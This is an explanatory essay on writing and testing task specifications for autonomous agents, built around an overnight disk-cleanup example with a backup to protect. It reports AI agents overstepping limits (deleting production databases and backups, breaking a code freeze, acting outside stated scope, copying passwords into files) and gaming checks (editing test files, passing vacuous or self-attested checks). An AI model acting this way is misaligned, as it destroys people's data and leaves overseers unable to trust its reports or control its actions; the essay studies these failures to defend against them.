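An agent that gets a reward only for success may practise for a long time before it earns anything. Signal temporal logic can provide earlier feedback, because it measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a condition. Suppose `/data` has to fall below 70%, and the disk that holds the archive has to stay below 90% so there is room for the next backup. The margins below are in percentage points:

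| Hour | `/data` in use | Margin for the goal | Archive disk in use | Margin for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | −22 | 84% | 6 |
| 1 | 81% | −11 | 86% | 4 |
| 2 | 68% | 2 | 87% | 3 |
| 3 | 65% | 5 | 91% | −1 |

With r for the goal margin and q for the safety margin, the score of the reach-avoid task is

$$\max_{t}\; \min\Big(r(t),\; \min_{s \le t} q(s)\Big)$$

This scores each hour by the lower of its goal margin and the worst safety margin so far, then takes the highest score. Here the highest score is 2, at hour 2, so the run passes even though the agent went on archiving and overfilled the archive disk. If safety has to last for the whole run, the score is the lower of the best goal margin and the worst safety margin across all hours. That score is −1, so the run fails.

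The difference matters in medicine, because a dose that reaches the therapeutic goal may still build up in the kidneys afterwards. In *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) apply the stricter version to drug dosing. The patient needs enough of the drug in the blood, but its concentration in the kidneys must never become toxic. They prove that a planner can solve the stricter task by first finding the states from which it can stay safe, and then counting a goal state only to the extent that it can stay safe from there. This holds even when unpredictable disturbances work against the planner.

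With graded scores, a method can score higher on average but succeed less often. Suppose one method always brings `/data` to 69%, a margin of 1 point below the 70% threshold. Another brings it to 50% four times out of five and leaves it at 75% the rest of the time. The second method's average margin is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15, so an agent that maximises the expected score chooses it and misses the goal in 20% of runs. The backup poses a different problem because it either exists or doesn't, so its score doesn't change until the backup is lost.

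The designer also has to decide when the agent receives the score. Liu and colleagues design a reward for finishing "as soon as possible" that uses these scores until the agent meets the specification. They compare giving one score at the end with giving one at every step, and propose a compromise based on only the most recent steps. Their method assumes that an agent can stay in the goal state once it reaches it, which may not be true if the goal depends on a disk that other programs keep writing to.

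### Limits instead of penalties

The designer may find it easier to choose an acceptable failure rate than to choose c. In *constrained* reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one quantity while keeping others within limits. For example, the deadline might be three hours, and the agent might be allowed to lose the backup in at most 1% of runs.

The agent should take any risk in the last hour, when deleting adds most to the chance of success. It reaches that hour in 25% of runs, after two failed attempts at archiving. If it then deletes with probability x, it loses the backup in 0.25 × 0.1 × x of all runs. This equals 1% when x is 0.4. The chance of success is

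$$0.75 + 0.25\,(0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5) = 91.5\%$$

The other 7.5% of runs end late with the backup intact.

No fixed penalty leads reliably to this policy. If the penalty c is below 4, the agent always deletes in the last hour and loses 2.5% of backups. If c is above 4, it never deletes in the last hour. At exactly 4, every mix of deleting and not deleting is equally good, so the reward doesn't steer the agent towards 0.4. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example where no weighted sum of rewards leads to the best policy.

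A common approach is to adjust the penalty during training. The penalty is then called a Lagrange multiplier, λ. After each batch of runs, the software changes it by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + 10 \times (\text{failure rate} - 0.01)\big)$$

where 10 is a step size the designer chooses. While λ is below 4, the agent deletes in the last hour, the failure rate is 2.5% and λ rises by 0.15 per batch. Above 4, the agent stops deleting and λ falls by 0.10. It therefore hovers around 4, a number that nobody had to calculate. The rises and falls balance if the agent deletes in 40% of the batches, which is the right mixture.

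But at any given moment the policy still either always deletes or never deletes, and the company gets whichever policy the agent had when training stopped. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multiplier part of the state and updating it while the agent works. The agent then takes more risks when recent losses are under the limit and fewer when they are over it.

Constraints can also replace some of the trial and error in designing rewards. In a chapter of *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Julien Roy and colleagues argue that adjusting a reward by hand takes several rounds and leaves loopholes for the agent to exploit. In their method, the designer states each required or forbidden behaviour as a constraint, and Lagrangian methods set the weights automatically. They tested this on control tasks relevant to video game characters, where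 a broken rule does little harm. The company would also need failed runs for the agent to learn from. If 2.5% of runs lose a backup, a batch of 1,000 runs would lose about 25, so the company should do this training on test copies.

### Whether a randomised gamble is acceptable

The 1% limit applies to the average risk, calculated before the run starts. In the last hour, the agent in effect chooses at random, with weighted odds, whether to delete, and if it chooses deletion, the backup faces a 10% risk. An administrator who would refuse that risk if the agent asked her shouldn't accept it just because the average is low.

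Over 1,000 servers, archiving alone finishes late on about 125. The policy reduces this to 75 but destroys ten backups, so it is worthwhile only if a lost backup is less than five times as bad as a late finish. This matches the threshold of 4 for c, which is measured from a late finish rather than from a success. Losing the only copy of a company's data is surely much worse than that. The policy would be easier to defend if the company could recreate the backups at modest cost, but even then a coin flip is a poor way to choose the servers. The company could allow deletion on those whose backups matter least and get the same number of successes with less damage.

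Randomising makes more sense for small, frequent harms such as failed database requests, where the administrator cares about the average. For the backup, she should require every run to comply. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes a method that covers both kinds of limit. It records in the state how much of each limit the agent has used and penalises runs that exceed it. The best policy keeps within the limits on average if the penalty is finite but large enough, and in every run if the penalty is infinite.

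An infinite penalty rules out deletion, but it also rules out archiving if archiving has even a one in 100,000 chance of damaging the backup. Infinite values are also awkward for learning. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) keeps its penalty bounded so that it can prove limits on how much reward the agent loses and how far it breaks the constraint while it learns. Blocking deletion completely in software, where possible, is simpler than any penalty.

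### Training language-model agents

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies some of these ideas to language models. For example, Ma and colleagues taught a model to meet time limits using a reward that gives nothing for a late answer. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models. It cites earlier uses of constraints in training from human feedback and in training models that control robots.

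GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. In its original form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. This can cancel out the size of a penalty. Suppose nine attempts out of ten free the disk and earn 1, and the tenth loses the backup and gets −c. The average is 0.9 − 0.1c and the standard deviation is 0.3(1 + c), so the adjusted scores are

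$$\text{success: } \frac{0.1\,(1+c)}{0.3\,(1+c)} \approx 0.33 \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \frac{-0.9\,(1+c)}{0.3\,(1+c)} = -3$$

These are the same whether c is 4 or 4,000. In larger groups with a wider range of outcomes, c has more effect, but the designer can't assume that a threshold calculated from expected rewards still holds, so she should measure how often the trained agent deletes the directory.

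For the seven-hour task, the company could use this reward:

A run that meets the specification earns 1, and one that runs out of time or budget earns 0. A report that the task is blocked earns 0.2 if a checker confirms the evidence. Anything on the failure list earns −100. Rewards are not discounted, and there is no hourly penalty. The agent sees the time, the remaining budget and which steps it has completed for each log. Software prevents it from deleting the largest directory, both during and after training.

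An agent earns 0.2 for reporting that it has no way forward. This is less than the 0.5 for archiving, so an agent with one hour left still prefers to archive, but it is enough to make a stuck agent report the problem instead of waiting for the deadline.

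## Instructing a language-model agent

Most administrators will write instructions in ordinary words for an agent that somebody else has trained. An instruction can include things that a reward can't, such as the reason for a rule or what to do when nobody is available to answer a question. But the agent can misread the instruction, guess at missing details, or break a limit it has read.

### Goals in Codex

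With a normal prompt, a coding agent does one piece of work, reports the result and waits. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also have a /goal command, which keeps the agent working turn after turn until a stated condition holds. OpenAI recommends defining six things in a goal:

| Part | What it settles | On the disk task |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What should be true at the end | `/data` is below 70% |
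| Verification | The test or output that proves it | A reading from the disk-usage script |
| Constraints | What must not get worse | The backup, the customer records, the database |
| Boundaries | What the agent may use | Old logs and the archive |
| Iteration policy | How to choose the next step after each attempt | Record the error, then decide whether to retry |
| Blocked condition | When to stop, and what to report | No permitted way to free the space remains |

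Constraints and boundaries correspond to the administrator's forbidden and permitted lists. None of the six parts covers the deadline, so she has to write it into the text. Codex tracks the budget separately.

Her specification doesn't yet have an iteration policy. In OpenAI's example, an agent speeding up a shop's checkout page records what it changed after each round, the speed test result and which experiment to try next. A similar record on `db-2` would help the engineer the outside program alerts after three failed attempts.

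OpenAI also warns against goals that are too narrow or too broad. "Fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the fault is in other software that the checkout depends on, and "improve the whole system" is too broad because it gives no specific result to check. A user can ask Codex to draft the goal from a plain description and then tighten the draft. This is a good way to find a missing section, but Codex can't add a constraint about the company's only backup unless it learns that there is only one.

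After each turn in OpenAI's Codex, the model doing the work compares the goal with evidence such as test results and files, and may mark the goal complete if the evidence supports this. Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal, or mark it as limited by its budget. When the budget runs out, Codex should stop the main work, summarise its progress and name the next useful step. OpenAI lists four states for a goal: active, paused, complete and budget-limited. The list has no blocked state, so the administrator has to read the agent's report to find out whether it is blocked.

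### Goals in Claude Code

In Claude Code, the user sets a goal by typing a condition of up to 4,000 characters, which also serves as the agent's instruction. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a good condition has one measurable end state, a stated way to prove it and any constraints that matter. After each turn, a separate small, fast model, by default a version of Haiku, judges the condition. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent uses the model's reason as guidance for its next turn. The other two verdicts, "met" and "impossible", clear the goal.

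Two details matter for an overnight job. Claude Code skips the check if a background command is still running when a turn ends. An archiving job takes an hour, so if one is running in the background at 06:00, there will be no verdict at the deadline. When a user resumes an interrupted session, Claude Code restores the goal but resets the turn count, the timer and the token count, so any limit based on those counters starts again.

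Setting a goal also doesn't change the agent's permissions. In manual mode, the agent stops to ask before any action the settings don't allow, and it could wait until morning for an answer. To leave it running unattended, the administrator needs auto mode, which removes these prompts. She then has to rely on the limits of the agent's account to restrict what it can do.

### Who decides that the task is finished

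The two products give the decision to different models, and a user can also give it to a script:

| Who decides | Evidence available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model that did the work | Everything in the session, plus anything it looks up | Its own misreading of the instruction |
| A separate small model | The condition and the conversation | Anything the agent didn't print |
| A script outside the agent's control | The actual state of the server | Anything its author didn't think to check |

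Suppose `/data/logs` also contains the company's invoices, in files whose names end in `.log`, and the agent archives them. If the same model then audits the work, it will probably make the same mistake and count the invoices as logs. A separate model doesn't start with the agent's assumptions, but it can read only the conversation, not the files. If the agent printed only "archived 4,000 old logs", that model has no way to detect the error. A script that compares the customer records before and after the run will find any that are missing, but only if the administrator specified that the invoices are customer records.

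Wrong verdicts also have different consequences. If the judge returns "met" too early, the disk stays full. If it returns "not yet met" when the agent has no permitted way forward, the agent has to keep trying, and it may try something forbidden on any extra turn. "Impossible" doesn't quite fit either, because it means that the condition can never hold, and an agent that only needs a password for the archive could succeed once somebody supplied it. The administrator should therefore write the condition so that a properly documented report of being blocked also ends the run.

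Neither company's guide reports how often its method gives the wrong verdict. A script is better for checking the disk goal because that goal is a number. Claude Code can run one after every turn through a *Stop hook*, a setting that uses the result of the user's script to determine whether the agent may stop. The agent must not be able to edit the script or the setting.

### The full instruction for the disk

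The administrator can now put her specification into words. Suppose the largest directory is `/data/exports`, the customer records are in `/data/customers`, the archive is a server named `arc-1`, and `disk-reading` is a script the agent can run but not change. She has moved the invoices to `/data/customers` and, to avoid risking the backup, has removed the largest directory from the permitted list.

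> Bring the filesystem `/data` on server `db-2` from 92% full to below 70% by 06:00 UTC on Tuesday, keeping its size at 1,000 GB. You may compress log files in `/data/logs` that are more than 30 days old, copy them to `arc-1`, and delete each original after you have checked its copy. Leave alone any log that a program is still writing to. Change nothing else on either server, and send no data to any other machine. `/data/exports` holds the company's only backup. Do not delete, move, overwrite or compress anything in it, or in `/data/customers`, even if this means missing the deadline. Keep the database open to customers. No more than one request in 1,000 may fail, and a refused connection counts as a failure. Do not change `disk-reading` or the program that supplies its figures. One archiving attempt takes about an hour and works about half the time. Make at most seven attempts and start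 none after 05:00. Spend at most 80 dollars and use at most 300 GB on `arc-1`. You will see the time and the remaining budget before each action. After each attempt, run `disk-reading`, print its full output and record any error. If an attempt fails, use the error to decide whether another could work. Stop when the reading is below 70%, when no permitted way remains, when the budget doesn't allow another attempt, or at 06:00, whichever comes first. You then have ten minutes to remove partial copies and write a report. Begin it with one of these words: SUCCESS, LATE, BUDGET, BLOCKED, FAILED, UNKNOWN. Use FAILED if you broke any rule above, and UNKNOWN if `disk-reading` gives no figure. Then give the last reading, what you tried, what you spent and what remains. If you are blocked, include the evidence and what you need from me. Being blocked is an acceptable result, so do not work around a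 rule to avoid it. If any name here fits two objects, or none, ask me before 23:00 on Monday. After that nobody will answer until morning, so leave the object alone and mention it in the report.

This fits within Claude Code's limit of 4,000 characters. The end condition for the separate model can be that the agent has printed a final report beginning with one of the six words. "Met" then means only that the run ended properly, and the report's first word gives the agent's account of how it ended. The administrator's own script checks whether that account is true.

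The instruction ranks the backup above the deadline because the two may conflict at 05:00, when nobody will be awake to choose. It also gives an explicit stopping point. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes research in which every model, when repeatedly asked for improvements, kept editing code that was already clean, and agents resumed editing after declaring the task done.

The program outside `db-2` already enforces the budget, and the administrator can also protect the backup in software by giving the agent's account read-only access to `/data/exports`. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a study in which agents working in loops exceeded their limit on rounds when it was stated only in the prompt. One loop ran for 67 rounds against a limit of 30.

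### A limit left out and a limit ignored

In 2026, a coding agent in the Cursor editor, running an Anthropic model, deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses relied on. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The user meant it to stay there, but according to the paper, the instruction didn't enforce this. The agent changed the live system and also deleted the backups, which were on the same storage volume.

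According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, an agent made by Replit deleted a production database in July 2025 despite a code freeze, which is an order not to change anything. The lost data included records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

If the missing limit caused the PocketOS deletion, naming the permitted environment in the instructions might have prevented it. Another instruction would have been less likely to help in the Replit case, where the agent was already under an order. In both cases, an account without permission to delete the live database would have stopped the agent regardless of its instructions. The two failures can also occur together, for example when an agent has a general rule against destructive commands but nobody has told it which database is live.

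### When the instruction doesn't name the target

Ji and colleagues measured what happens when parts of an instruction are missing. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or feature of a tool. The researchers varied how clearly the instruction stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). Each family therefore has 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. Within a family, the server and the correct action stayed the same.

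Programs then compared the state before and after each run. A run was a safe success only if the agent did the intended thing and nothing more. The agent crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than necessary. The agents ran without asking for permission before each action.

| Agent software and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Asked a question | Crossed a boundary, among runs in which the agent acted |
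|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 38% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 27% | 45% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25% | 32% | 11% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 16% | 33% | 32% | 68% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 56% |

The figures in the last column cover only runs in which the agent acted, although the paper's abstract gives them as a share of all runs. The agents crossed a boundary in 27–46% of all runs.

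The precision of the target mattered most. When the instruction gave the object's full name, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because if "the old one" fits four objects, a random guess is right only a quarter of the time. The more worrying result is that agents often guessed anyway, acting in about 60% of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 71% when the target was exact.

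Leaving the action vague did less harm, lowering safe successes from 50.9% of runs with an action to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can often work out the intended action if the target is unique. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An administrator therefore can't expect an agent to be more careful just because her instruction mentions a production server. She has to specify the precautions, such as checking each copy before deleting the original.

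Even with exact targets, agents crossed a boundary in almost a third of the runs in which they took an action. This was most common in tasks that used shared controls. Agents went beyond the necessary scope in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with 14.4% on tasks such as closing old issues. One infrastructure task is to shorten how long a system keeps its debugging logs, an obvious way to free disk space. On a shared logging system, that change could delete logs from every server in the company. The line "change nothing else on either server" rules out that change for `db-2`.

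Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and larger ones might do better. Each task had only one correct action, so an agent that found a reasonable alternative got no credit. Real companies often have a person who approves risky commands, but the test did not include this step.

### Whether agents infer limits or follow the text

Even when the target is clear, users rarely list everything that is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy up a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and `.env.old` holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents shown in the paper deleted `.env.old`. A file or log can be old and still be needed.

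The researchers tested how much a stated limit helps by running 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a block of text that set out what the user had authorised, keeping everything else the same.

| Model in Claude Code | Out-of-scope action, limits stated | Out-of-scope action, limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

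The abstract reports the rise from 0% to 17.1% as a result for Claude Code, but Claude Code was running GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model. The rise was smaller with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 but still statistically significant.

Qu and colleagues conclude that when a prompt spells out the limits, the agent stops inferring them and matches its actions to the text. The experiment shows that stating the limits changes what agents do, but it doesn't show how. An agent that understood the statement and one that merely matched its words would both leave the passwords alone. To tell them apart, a test would need a harmful action that the statement implied but didn't name. Without the statement, the agents still stayed within the limits in 79–84% of runs. They may have inferred those limits, or they may have had little reason to cross them.

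The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied the wording, files and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points and was not statistically significant. In a partial repeat of the smaller test with MiniMax-M2.7, the rate without stated limits was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Stating the limits therefore seems to help a lot in some situations and very little in others.

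A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), searched for situations in which agents overstep. It tested 20 combinations of agent software and model, with 500 runs each. As the runs went on, the study's program chose more scenarios of the kinds in which agents had already overstepped. It also added pressure, such as a claim that a demonstration was five minutes away. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of the 10,000 runs. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the method was designed to provoke overstepping.

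One of the added phrases was an invitation to clean up anything else. An agent that then deletes extra files has arguably done as it was told, so the administrator should keep such phrases out of her instruction. In another scenario, all four combinations shown in the paper copied a live database's password into a file while moving data between databases. Her instruction doesn't cover this, but she could add that the agent must not write any password to a file or include one in its report.

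The agent software accounted for 56% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model explained, compared with 21% for the language model and 23% for the way the two combined. But the two studies differ on which software is safest. With Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands overstepped in 1.1% of runs in the first study and 42.8% in the second, while Claude Code overstepped in 27.7% and 19.6%. The first study counted only forbidden actions that the researchers had listed in advance, while the second also counted any unrequested addition or deletion of a file, including ones a user might have accepted. Because the results differ so much, neither ranking is a good reason to choose one product over the other.

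*SNARE* also found 26 scenarios in which at least 80% of the combinations tested overstepped. Several of these scenarios explicitly forbade the action, and in one of them all 14 combinations overstepped. This suggests that a written ban is sometimes not enough, although when every combination fails, the reason may also be that the checker flags a file the task requires.

### Limits that agents read and break

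Newer models also break stated limits in tests. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests eight models on authorised attempts to break into computer systems, where the instruction states which machines are in scope. When the only way to reach the goal was outside that scope, the models went outside it in an estimated 13–66% of runs. Models of very similar ability differed significantly in how often they did this, so an administrator can't assume that a more capable model will respect her limits. An agent cleaning a disk has less reason to break into things, but the 720 GB case has the same structure, because the agent can only reach 70% by touching protected files.

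Some rules are harder for agents to follow than others. *Harness-IF* (2026) scored 12 frontier models on 256 rules in coding tasks with several turns. Every model did worse on rules that went against its default behavior than on rules in general. On `db-2`, deleting the largest directory is an obvious way to free space, so the rule that protects `/data/exports` may go against an agent's default behavior. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) studied the files of standing instructions that software projects keep for coding agents. Agents followed these instructions more often than not, but some instructions had almost no effect. An average compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will follow any one of the administrator's rules.

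General advice seems particularly weak. Do and colleagues, whose benchmark covers 11 kinds of misbehaviour, gave agents written rules about inspecting relevant files and staying within the task. They also tried giving the agents narrower tools, such as one that can edit only a single function. All the agents in this test used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| What the researchers added | Average misbehaviour rate, smolagents | Average misbehaviour rate, OpenHands |
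|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Narrower tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Rules and tools chosen for each task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

The written rules made almost no difference on average. Agents did best when they received only the rules and tools that a second model selected to suit their task. The improvement was smaller in OpenHands, which may be because agents there could still bypass the new tools by using the ordinary file editor or the command line.

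These rules were general instructions to be careful, whereas the administrator's rules name specific directories and actions, so the result doesn't show that hers would fail. But it suggests that a narrow tool would be worth building. She could replace the agent's command-line access with a single command that archives a named log, checks the copy and only then deletes the original. The agent then couldn't delete the backup or skip the check.

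### Asking before acting

When a name in the instruction fits two objects, the safest thing an agent can do is ask which one is meant, but many models don't. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which ten language models all asked for clarification too rarely, and even less often as conversations grew longer. In another, agents tended to invent missing details for a tool call instead of asking for them. Models may notice the problem and still not ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. Giving them extra documents made them even less likely to ask. The study covered question answering, so the same may not hold for an agent with a whole server to read.

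Asking has a cost, because somebody has to answer and the agent may have to wait. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only if the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next. In a simple version of this rule, p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

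$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a directory contains only old logs, and asking the administrator uses $20 of their time. Asking is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $400. The agent should therefore ask before deleting files that have no other copy, but not about which compression format to use.

The agents in UnderSpecBench asked more often as the target became vaguer, which raises p, but a larger possible loss, L, made little difference. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 42% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 47% when it would spread. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target, unlike danger alone, gives an agent a specific question to ask. The administrator can make up for this by stating which actions the agent must ask about, however sure it is.

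The *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, also affects how often an agent asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32% of runs in Codex but only 11% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex gives the model a specific tool for asking, and they recommend choosing a harness that has one. But the extra questions didn't prevent harm in their tests. The model crossed a boundary in about a third of runs in both harnesses, and its rate of safe success was lower in Codex (16%) than in OpenCode (25%). Asking still has the advantage of telling the user what is missing, unlike stopping silently after a trial run.

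An agent can also ask too many questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an agent questioned a simulated user before starting a programming task. Its results often stopped improving, or got worse, as the number of questions rose. The researchers then trained a model to ask only for information that mattered and that the user could supply. It did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

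Requests for permission can also wear people out. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests. Most may have been harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything can easily approve a dangerous command out of habit.

On the disk task, the timing of a question matters as much as its content. If the agent asks at 02:00 and the administrator is asleep until 08:00, the agent either misses the deadline or guesses. She can instead give it read-only access at 22:00 and ask it to list the exact files and directories it thinks each name in the instruction refers to, along with anything it can't resolve. If the list includes an invoice that somebody left in `/data/logs`, she can move it before she gives the agent permission to delete anything.

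## Testing the specification before the agent runs

The instruction for `db-2` is complete, but the administrator hasn't tried it on anything yet. Six tests can find faults in it while they are still easy to fix. She can do most of the testing on paper and the rest on a test copy of the server.

### Does an agent that does nothing pass?

The simplest test is to run the checker on a server that no agent has touched. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an equivalent test on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns only empty replies also passes. These tasks make up 6% of the retail set and 38% of the airline set, where the empty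 agent scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

Zhu and colleagues check benchmarks for two properties. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. It has outcome validity when a positive result means the agent actually succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

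If an agent does nothing on `db-2`, `/data` stays at 92% and the administrator's script correctly records "out of time". But an agent could also print BLOCKED and stop without attempting the task. That would meet the end condition she gave Claude Code, so her script has to check for evidence that the agent was blocked before recording that result.

An idle run shouldn't trigger anything on the failure list either, but the test shows that it can. Suppose customers send 500 requests overnight, and the database ordinarily drops one request in 2,000. The chance that it drops at least one during the night is 22% (1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰). One failure in 500 is over the limit of one in 1,000, so on those nights the script would record a failure even though the agent had done nothing. She changes the line to require at least three failed requests as well as a rate above one in 1,000, which reduces false alarms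 to about 0.2% of nights.

### Can any agent succeed within the rules?

Some engineers use software to generate controllers directly from temporal-logic formulas. They call a specification *realizable* if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) defines the software's problem as finding such a strategy or establishing that none exists. By this standard the disk task is unrealizable, because archiving could fail seven times in a row, and almost any task on a real server would be unrealizable too. The administrator can instead accept a high enough probability of success, here 99.2%, and then check the limits that don't depend on chance.

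The seven attempts fit within the deadline and the spending cap, and the archive allowance is large enough. But the specification doesn't include how much space the old logs take up. If the logs more than 30 days old come to only 200 GB, archiving all of them brings usage to 72%, and more attempts won't help. So she has to add up the sizes of the old logs as well as the protected files.

She should also check that the agent has something to do at every stage, as SOTERIA does for written plans. In an example from He and colleagues, a plan covers every case because it cancels a booking made within the last 24 hours and refuses to cancel an older one.

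The disk instruction has a gap of this kind. After an attempt, the agent stops if the reading is below 70%, and tries again or reports if it is higher. If `disk-reading` gives no figure, the instruction specifies only which word to put at the top of the final report, so the agent could go on archiving without knowing how full the disk is. The administrator adds that the agent should repeat the reading once and stop if there is still no figure.

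### Does a condition hold only because its trigger never occurs?

A model checker is a program that tests whether a design satisfies a temporal-logic formula. It can report success for a bad reason. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the usual example, a rule that an acknowledgement follows every request:

$$\Box\,(\text{request} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{acknowledgement})$$

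A system that never produces a request satisfies this rule vacuously, like the agent that closed the database to avoid failed requests. Roughly, a formula holds vacuously if some part of it doesn't affect the result. One can test the rule above by replacing "acknowledgement" with something that is always false. If the formula still holds, no request ever occurred. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa observed that vacuity was a serious problem in practice. Most early work on detecting it used a definition from Beer and colleagues, and Kupferman and Vardi were among those who extended the methods.

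*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the same fault is common in scripts that check agents' work. It calls a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it is meant to check is missing, so an agent can pass by deleting the file it was supposed to correct. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj found 47 such checks in their own published catalogue, all of which had passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citation formats that appeared in its list of real cases, so it never examined an invented case from an unknown series of law reports.

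On `db-2`, a script lists the customer records before the run and checks afterwards that none is missing. If the script reads the wrong directory, its list is empty and the check passes even if the agent deletes records. To catch this error, the administrator can have the script print the number of records it found. She can also delete one record on the test copy and see whether the script reports it missing.

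Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a related fault they call self-attestation, in which the agent supplies the value that the check uses. If the administrator's script takes its list of archived logs from the agent's report, it won't check any log the report omits. The script should instead compare the listings of `/data/logs` from before and after the run.

### Can the agent succeed by breaking an assumption?

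Many specifications require a result only if the environment behaves in a certain way. Majumdar and colleagues use a robot in a small maze to show how this can go wrong. The robot has to keep visiting two corners, but a moving obstacle can block its way. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting two other corners, so it always moves out of the way eventually.

An existing tool produced a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move, then goes to one of the obstacle's corners and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption that it will is false. The specification requires the robot to visit its own corners only if the assumption holds, so the strategy satisfies the specification even though the robot visits neither corner. Majumdar and colleagues report that such tools regularly produce strategies like this.

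Their solution is to require that, at every point, the environment can still meet its assumptions. No ordinary condition on runs can express this requirement, because it depends on what could still happen as well as what does happen. They built it into the method that searches for a strategy, without increasing the order of the method's running time.

For the disk task, the administrator can list her assumptions and ask which of them the agent could make false. For example, she assumes that the archive has room. An agent could fill its 300 GB allowance with useless copies and then report, truthfully and with evidence, that it has no permitted way left to reach the goal. Her definition of "blocked" assumes that the agent did not cause the obstacle, so she has her script reject any BLOCKED report where it did.

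### What is the cheapest run that passes?

An agent has no reason to do more than the specification requires, so whoever writes it should work out the least an agent could do to satisfy it and decide whether that would be acceptable. Some benchmarks accept work that they shouldn't. Zhu and colleagues found that in 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the checker only looks for certain text from the database in the agent's messages, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database. SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, gave agents write access to its own test files, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

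On `db-2`, the run that takes the least work archives just enough on its first attempt. At midnight the disk is 69.9% full, so the agent stops as instructed with six attempts unused, reports SUCCESS and loses its access. Ordinary use adds one percentage point a day, so by 06:00 the disk is 70.15% full and the import doesn't have the space it needs.

The instruction misstates the specification. The specification requires usage to be below 70% at the 06:00 reading, but an agent following the instruction stops at the first reading below 70%. Rereading either text alone would not reveal this mistake. The administrator changes the stopping point to 69.5%, which leaves room for twice the expected growth.

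### Do careful and careless runs get different verdicts?

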